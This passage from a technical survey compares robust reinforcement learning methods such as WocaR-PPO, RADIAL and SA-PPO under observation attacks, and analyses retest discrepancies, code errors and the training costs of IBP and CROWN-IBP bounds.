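$V_{\text{worst}}$ is the value of acting on the worst observation that a short gradient search finds, and $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average value over random observations in the box. At $\kappa=1$ the target resembles the one in WocaR-RL. Suppose that on the ledge only a rare observation makes the robot move right, so $V_{\text{random}}\approx1$ and $V_{\text{worst}}=-1$. With $\kappa=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.9$, stepping onto the ledge is worth 0.36. The robot would still choose the safe 0.5, but 0.36 is much less pessimistic than −0.9. In VALT-SOFT, a second network learns to generate damaging observations. Neither version uses certified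 bounds, since both the gradient search and the network may miss the worst observation.

The table gives the lowest mean reward under any attack, using the same radii as before and 0.15 for Ant.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −128 | 871 | 540 | −404 |
| SA-PPO with memory | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| ATLA-PPO | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
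| PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,235 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 2,700 |
| WocaR-PPO | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |
| SAC | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC with SA penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

VALT did best on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper, however, SAC without any robust training scored 2,979, more than any PPO agent, so the base algorithm mattered more on this robot than the robust loss. On Ant, SA-PPO with memory beat both versions of VALT. Nakanishi and colleagues also tried combining WocaR-RL with SAC, but the combination performed inconsistently across the four robots.

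### Original and later scores

The next table compares the lowest rewards that Liang and colleagues reported in 2022 with those from later tests at the same radii. The February 2025 scores come from Li and colleagues, who retrained the older methods as baselines for CAR-PPO. The 2026 WocaR-PPO scores are for the version with an SA penalty.

| Method and robot | 2022 | February 2025 | June 2025 | September 2026 |
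|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-PPO, HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 2,270 | 1,566 | 4,397 |
| WocaR-PPO, Hopper | 2,390 | 1,171 | 1,575 | 1,151 |
| WocaR-PPO, Walker2d | 2,722 | 1,064 | 3,791 | 4,444 |
| WocaR-PPO, Ant | 3,164 | 1,830 | −637 | – |
| RADIAL-PPO, HalfCheetah | 2,674 | 1,327 | – | 4,028 |
| RADIAL-PPO, Hopper | 1,439 | 993 | – | 859 |
| RADIAL-PPO, Walker2d | 1,395 | 426 | – | 543 |
| RADIAL-PPO, Ant | 1,544 | 2,364 | – | – |

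In February 2025, WocaR-PPO's worst rewards were 42% to 61% lower than in 2022. On Hopper and Walker2d, its natural rewards had barely changed (3,629 and 4,226), so the loss came entirely from weaker performance under attack. On HalfCheetah and Ant, natural reward was lower too, by 22% and 27%, which suggests that training had gone less well.

The drop on Hopper is the best established. WocaR-PPO scored between 1,151 and 1,575 in all three retests, and Robust Sarsa was the most damaging attack each time. On Walker2d the later scores range from 1,064 to 4,444, so they don't show whether the 2022 result was too high or too low.

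The tables that Li and colleagues published in December 2025 repeat plain PPO's worst rewards from February, so they are not an independent check on it. They add ARPO, which trains against the strongest attacker. WocaR-PPO's February scores beat ARPO's worst rewards on every robot except Walker2d, and its natural rewards were 1.7 to 3.3 times as high. In the June study, ATLA-PPO, which also trains against a learned attacker, had higher worst rewards than WocaR-PPO on three of the four robots, but it trained for two to five times as many steps.

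### Why the scores differ

Chance differences between training runs are probably a large part of the explanation. The two 2025 studies tested WocaR-PPO in very similar ways, both with the official code, networks without memory, the same number of training steps (2 million, or 10 million on Ant) and an agent of median performance. Yet the worst rewards they measured for it on Walker2d were 1,064 and 3,791. That difference is larger than WocaR-PPO's lead over RADIAL-PPO on any robot in 2022.

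Changing a single setting can have an equally large effect. When Li and colleagues raised one coefficient of their CAR-PPO from 10 to 100, its worst reward on Walker2d rose from 1,098 to 4,303. Their main table lists the better version. They also adjusted some settings of the older methods, but researchers usually have more reason to tune their own method carefully.

The attackers also differed. Nakanishi and colleagues trained theirs with both PPO and SAC. Without the SAC attackers, WocaR-PPO's lowest score would have been 2,630 instead of 1,566 on HalfCheetah, and 896 instead of −637 on Ant. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against six kinds of agent, and found that the strongest combinations against one agent were rarely the strongest against another. A test with a few fixed attackers can therefore make an agent look robust only because none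 of those attackers works well against it.

The 2022 agents had memory, while the WocaR-PPO agents in all three retests did not, which may have contributed to the lower scores on Hopper. Under Robust Sarsa, SA-PPO scored 3,514 on Hopper with memory in June 2025, but 1,407 without it in February. Memory does not always protect an agent, since SA-PPO with memory fell to 281 on Walker2d.

The 2026 scores are hard to compare directly with the others because Andam and colleagues used a newer version of the simulated robots and rewrote every method. While rewriting them, they found that the released WocaR-PPO code differs from the published method. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of how it handles reachable actions, but the code computes a box of them with IBP and searches inside it with PGD. The code always uses a radius of 0.01 for this box, although the tests allow perturbations of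 0.05 to 0.15. The box can therefore leave out actions that an attacker could cause, and the critic's values may be too high for the test radius. The code also omits the state importance weights. The rewritten version raises the radius to its full value during training, so its critic should be more pessimistic.

They also found an error in the SA-PPO code that later projects copied. The regulariser's search for a damaging observation starts at the clean one, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away. Early in training, the error makes this noise too small to help much.

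### Which rankings hold

Robust training mostly kept its advantage over plain PPO in the two 2025 studies. SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO had a higher worst reward than plain PPO in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions, both in the June study, were SA-PPO on Walker2d and WocaR-PPO on Ant.

WocaR-PPO still outperforms RADIAL-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d. It also did so on HalfCheetah in February 2025, but in 2026 RADIAL scored slightly higher there when both methods had the SA penalty. On Ant the order reversed, with RADIAL-PPO scoring 2,364 and WocaR-PPO 1,830.

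Later tests contradict the claim that WocaR-PPO is the most robust method on all four robots. In the June 2025 study, PA-ATLA-PPO beat it on HalfCheetah and Ant, though PA-ATLA-PPO had trained for more steps. Walker2d was the only robot on which WocaR-PPO beat SA-PPO in both 2025 studies, and its lead there in the February study was only 67 points.

The retests on Ant also undermine SA-PPO's score of −1,296 under the PA-AD attack in 2022, a prominent piece of evidence against methods that only keep actions stable. In the two 2025 studies, SA-PPO's lowest scores under any attack were 2,355 and 3,196, both higher than WocaR-PPO's.

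## What the training costs

Bound-based training avoids the time-consuming step of collecting episodes for a learned attacker. It still takes longer than ordinary training because it involves computing bounds at every update, training additional networks, raising the radius slowly and finding good settings.

Training times from different papers are hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a RADIAL-PPO agent for 4.1 million steps in about 1.5 hours on a desktop processor (AMD 3700X). Liang and colleagues report that the same method took 3.2 hours for 4 million steps with a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

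### Bounds at every update

Let $T$ be the time an ordinary update takes on one batch of data. Melis and colleagues put the time for an IBP update at $2T$. An update with an $M$-step PGD search takes $(M+1)T$, so with ten steps it takes 11 times as long as an ordinary update. CAR-DQN can use either method to find its worst-case error, so the choice affects its training time.

These estimates are for image classifiers, but RADIAL's training times fit them well. On ProcGen, Oikarinen and colleagues took about 4 hours to train a standard agent and 8 to train a RADIAL agent, on an RTX 2080 or a Tesla P100. Their A3C agents, trained with 16 CPU workers and four GPUs, took about 4 hours for 20 million steps of standard training and another 4 hours for 10 million steps of RADIAL training.

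On Atari, RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours to train and SA-DQN took 35 on a machine with two 12-core processors and an RTX 2080. The 17 hours include training the standard agent that RADIAL starts from. Oikarinen and colleagues call RADIAL-DQN roughly six times faster than SA-DQN, but that figure excludes the standard agent's training time, so it applies only when a standard agent is already available. Much of the difference probably comes from SA-DQN's use of CROWN-IBP, a tighter bound that takes more computation.

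### Extra networks

Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-DQN took only 18 hours to train, one more than RADIAL-DQN, even though it trains three Q-networks. They state that all agents trained for 6 million frames on the same hardware. However, their times for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, 35 and 17 hours, are identical to those Oikarinen and colleagues had already published, and the earlier RADIAL-DQN run covered 10.5 million steps. If Liang and colleagues reused the older figures, the one-hour difference is between runs on different machines with different amounts of training.

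For WocaR-PPO, Liang and colleagues report that the 50-step search for the worst reachable action takes 1.68 seconds for a batch of 128 and accounts for 18% of the training time. Both figures can be right only if the search runs rarely. Searching once for each of the 15,625 batches in two million steps would take 7.3 hours, about three times as long as the whole Hopper run. One search per training iteration, which covers about 2,048 steps, would fit both figures much better.

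### Extra environment steps

The next table gives the number of environment steps and the training times that Liang and colleagues measured on GTX 1080 Ti cards. The time per million steps is calculated from these two numbers.

| Method | Hopper: hours / million steps | Hopper: hours per million | Ant: hours / million steps | Ant: hours per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3.0 / 2.0 | 1.50 | 8.9 / 10.0 | 0.89 |
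| RADIAL-PPO | 3.2 / 4.0 | 0.80 | 10.2 / 10.0 | 1.02 |
| ATLA-PPO | 5.6 / 5.0 | 1.12 | 12.8 / 10.0 | 1.28 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 5.2 / 5.0 | 1.04 | 12.3 / 10.0 | 1.23 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.3 / 2.0 | 1.15 | 8.7 / 7.5 | 1.16 |

WocaR-PPO was the fastest method on both robots, but these measurements do not support all of the paper's claims about its speed. Liang and colleagues write that it takes less than half as long as the ATLA methods and RADIAL-PPO on the simpler robots. On Hopper, it took less than half as long as the ATLA methods but 72% as long as RADIAL-PPO. They also mention 4 hours of training on Ant, against at least 7 for the ATLA methods, while the table lists 8.7 hours and more than 12. Their claim of a 32% reduction in training time on Ant matches the table if the comparison is with ATLA-PPO.

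Each step of WocaR-PPO takes longer than a step of RADIAL-PPO, so its total training time is shorter only because it stops after fewer steps. The step counts for the older methods follow the settings in earlier papers, so they don't measure how soon each method reached a given reward.

Liang and colleagues also compared the methods after the same number of training steps, and RADIAL-PPO seemed to need its longer runs. Its natural reward on Walker2d was 2,143 after 2 million steps, compared with 5,251 after full training. Shorter training reduced PA-ATLA-PPO's reward much less on Hopper, where its lowest reward under attack was 1,458 after 2 million steps and 1,529 after 5 million.

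The saving on Ant is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, Liang and colleagues write that WocaR-PPO trained for as many steps as plain PPO on every robot, which would mean 10 million on Ant instead of 7.5 million. At the measured speed, 10 million steps would take 11.6 hours, longer than SA-PPO or RADIAL-PPO took. The two 2025 retests of WocaR-PPO used 10 million steps on Ant.

Extra steps may add only an hour or two in a fast simulator, but on a physical robot they could be the main expense. At 50 steps per second, 2 million steps take about 11 hours of continuous operation and 5 million take about 28, not counting repairs or resets.

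CAROL is attractive because it needed only 900,000 real steps on Ant. CAMP's robust phase on Atari added just a tenth to the number of training steps, but its certificates can require many more. On CartPole, certifying one agent at one noise level takes 10,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each. That can total 2 million steps, as many as WocaR-PPO's entire training on Hopper.

### The slow rise of the radius

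IBP training can become unstable if it starts at the full radius, so most of an agent's robust training uses smaller radii. RADIAL-DQN uses the full radius only for the last ninth of its robust phase, and RADIAL-A3C for the last third. On ProcGen, Oikarinen and colleagues started at a radius of $10^{-10}$ and raised it exponentially at first, then linearly. Melis and colleagues likewise used half of all training epochs to raise the radius for their CIFAR-10 image classifiers.

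Larger radii can make this phase far longer. The 66 runs in Wu and Vorobeychik's longest curriculum for Pong total about 297 million steps, 28 times as many as RADIAL-DQN used, including its standard training.

On ProcGen, Oikarinen and colleagues got similar results whether they started robust training from scratch or from a fully trained agent, and starting from scratch took less compute overall. On Atari, they found that starting from a trained agent generally made robust training more effective.

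### When tighter bounds are worth the time

CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and then bounds the final output with linear functions. Oikarinen and colleagues found that RADIAL-PPO with IBP took about two thirds as long to train as SA-PPO with CROWN-IBP on the MuJoCo robots. They also trained RADIAL-DQN with both kinds of bound. The table gives rewards without an attack and under PGD at 5/255.

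| Game | RADIAL-DQN with IBP | RADIAL-DQN with CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.2 / 29.1 | 34.0 / 25.75 |
| BankHeist | 1,349.5 / 1,182.5 | 1,337.5 / 1,328.5 |
| RoadRunner | 44,495 / 23,820 | 35,240 / 18,315 |

Under attack, agents trained with IBP, which takes less computation, scored as well as or better than those trained with CROWN-IBP on three of the four games. On BankHeist, the paper's comparison of the two bounds lists 1,348 for IBP at 5/255, but this is the agent's score at 3/255. The correct score is 1,182.5, which is lower than CROWN-IBP's, unless CROWN-IBP's listed score is also from 3/255. Each score comes from a single trained agent, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

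SA-DQN is more sensitive to loose bounds. With IBP it still won every game of Pong at 1/255 but failed completely on BankHeist, probably because its fixed margin is harder to meet when the intervals are wide.

More recent evidence comes from image classification, where Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned IBP, CROWN-IBP and two newer methods. They found that the benefit of a tighter bound depends on the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one CROWN-IBP network classified 76.3% of clean images correctly and was provably robust on 60.9%, while a comparable IBP network reached 71.4% and 55.5%. At 8/255, two networks with clean accuracy of about 52.5% were provably robust on almost the same share of images, 35.1% with IBP and 34.4% with CROWN-IBP.

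CROWN-IBP can also move gradually from its tighter bounds to plain IBP as the radius increases. Kaulen and colleagues got the best certified results at a radius of 2/255 by keeping much of the weight on the tighter bounds, but at 8/255 reducing that weight almost to zero was essential.

The extra computation may help more if it is used for an attack than for a tighter bound. SABR finds a damaging input with PGD and applies IBP only to a small box around it, while MTL-IBP mixes a PGD loss with an IBP loss. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, both reached about 80% clean accuracy and 64% certified accuracy. They were more accurate than CROWN-IBP and took less time to tune. Their training losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but a verifier can still certify the finished network.

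For a new reinforcement learning task, IBP is therefore a sensible first choice, particularly with a tolerant loss such as RADIAL's. CROWN-IBP is worth trying if training with IBP collapses, or if the radius is small and there is time to tune it. CROWN-IBP isn't always better at a small radius, though. On RoadRunner, it did worse than IBP after training at 1/255.

Tighter bounds are more practical after training, when each input needs only one computation, but they can still be too slow for an agent in operation. Melis and colleagues took 7.4 hours to train one CIFAR-10 classifier at 2/255 and 72.5 hours to check 10,000 images with a sequence of increasingly powerful verifiers. The checks averaged 26 seconds per image, whereas an Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame chooses about 15 actions per second.

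### Tuning

The time for one training run does not include failed runs or runs used only to choose settings. For RADIAL-DQN, Oikarinen and colleagues considered four learning rates, four exploration rates, four batch sizes and six values of $\kappa$, the weight on the nominal loss. A full grid would contain 384 combinations. Tuning almost entirely on Pong limited the computation needed.

The ProcGen experiments for RADIAL took an estimated 200 to 300 GPU hours, including early tuning and tests. Training one standard agent and one RADIAL agent for each of the three games would have taken only 36 GPU hours. Tuning $\kappa$ as well would have taken more time. Liang and colleagues trained 30 WocaR-PPO agents and chose a typical one. Training all 30 on Hopper would take 69 hours, not counting the grid search or training attackers for the tests.

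Careful tuning can change which method looks better. In an earlier benchmark on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP had almost equal clean accuracy, and their certified accuracy differed by about one point. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned them, CROWN-IBP led by about five points on both measures in the example above. Using one H100 graphics card per search, finding these settings took 318 hours for CROWN-IBP and 96 for IBP. At 8/255, the searches took 457 hours for CROWN-IBP and 159 for IBP.

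Kaulen and colleagues ran an automatic search with up to 300 training trials for each method and radius. The goal was to find networks with a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, rather than a single best network. Half as many trials often gave similar results, but some important improvements appeared only near the end of the search.

The most influential settings included $\kappa$ and the length of the early training phases. Several recent studies had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, but Kaulen and colleagues found that it was crucial for IBP and CROWN-IBP. They also got better results by training longer on the clean loss than earlier work had. RADIAL keeps $\kappa$ fixed throughout its robust phase. Decreasing $\kappa$ gradually might improve RADIAL too, but the classifier results don't establish this for agents whose training data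 change with their policy.

A large search can also make a method look better than it is. Many researchers tune classifiers on the same test images they use for the final scores. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, every method had worse results at 2/255. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when researchers choose the agent that did best against a set of attackers and then report its reward against those same attackers.

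Repeating each trial would help, but it multiplies the computing time. Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting only once during their search, and later found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points between random seeds. Robust agents vary far more between training runs, so a search with one run per setting can easily select an agent that did well by chance instead of a good setting. Five runs for each of RADIAL-DQN's 384 combinations, at 17 hours each, would take almost four years on a single machine.
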